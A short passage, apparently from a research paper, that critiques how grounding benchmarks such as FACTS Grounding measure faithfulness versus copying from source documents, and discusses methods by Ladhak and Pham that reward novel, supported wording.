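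Jia and colleagues did put documents in the prompt, but their main results cover recall, exact matches, F1 and fabrication, not coverage or density. Those results don't show whether the model learned to paraphrase more accurately or just to copy more of its answers from the documents. FACTS Grounding has the same gap, because a reply made of well-chosen quotations could pass both of its checks. The people who wrote its requests were also told to avoid ones that needed logical reasoning or expert knowledge, where quotations would be least adequate.

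Ladhak and colleagues' selector and Pham and colleagues' reward for self-written sentences both favored text that was supported and newly worded, and both reduced copying. A similar condition could be added to the product, but it would be wrong for a drug leaflet or a statute, where the exact wording helps make the answer useful.
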